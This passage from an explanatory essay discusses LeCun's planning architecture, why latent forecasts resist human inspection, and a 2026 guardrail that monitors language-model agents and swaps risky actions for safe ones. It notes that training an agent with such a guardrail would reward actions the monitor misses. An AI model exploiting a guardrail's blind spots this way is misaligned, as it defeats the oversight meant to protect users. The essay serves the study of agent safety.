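The essay also describes a "configurator", a module that adjusts the others for each task, including the weights in the cost. People can change the system's motivation only through this module, and LeCun left open how it would learn to make these adjustments. This matters for retargeting because, in the full architecture, a trained network could convert the operator's order into a cost and might misinterpret an unfamiliar order, as the VLAs did. In V-JEPA 2-AC, the operator's photograph goes directly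 into the score.

In the systems built so far, people cannot read the forecasts in their raw form. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, lists this as a drawback of LeCun's approach, because predicting abstract features produces no picture for a person to look at. The team that built the hierarchical robot planner trained a separate decoder to turn predicted features into images, but used it only to illustrate how the planner works.

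Readable forecasts would still not reveal the failures that Tian and colleagues measured. For all but one of the failing plans on Wall, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image is. The predicted cost barely distinguished failing plans from successful ones, scoring 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A person who inspected such a forecast would see the agent at its goal. Inspection can therefore catch a plan whose forecast includes something terrible, which would help with a badly chosen cost, but not harm that the model fails to predict.

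### Guardrails for language-model agents

Most guardrails for current AI agents block model outputs that they classify as unacceptable. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, point out that refusing to act is not always safe, for example when a car stops responding in the middle of a junction. They use control theory to build a guardrail that monitors a language-model agent's actions, predicts whether they lead towards a failure and replaces a risky action with a safe one, much like the predictive safety filter for MPC.

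A safety filter for a machine uses equations of motion, which don't exist for an online shop. Pandya and colleagues therefore make the predictions within the AI model's internal representation of the world, and use reinforcement learning to train the guardrail to avoid failures. The same guardrail can work with different agents. They tested it in simulated driving and e-commerce, where the outcomes to avoid included collisions and bankruptcy. It reliably kept the agents away from them without reducing their task performance.

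This guardrail corrects an action after the agent has proposed it, whereas LeCun's guardrails are part of the score that the planner minimises. An agent that doesn't use the guardrail's score is not searching for the guardrail's mistakes, so accuracy on ordinary actions is a better guide to how well the guardrail will work than it would be in LeCun's design. That advantage could disappear if developers trained the agent with the guardrail in place, because training would then reward any action that the guardrail missed and that improved the result.

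Collisions and bankruptcy are also unusually easy to define, and a simulator can produce as many examples of them as training requires. For an assistant that sends messages and runs code, someone would first have to specify which outcomes count as failures.
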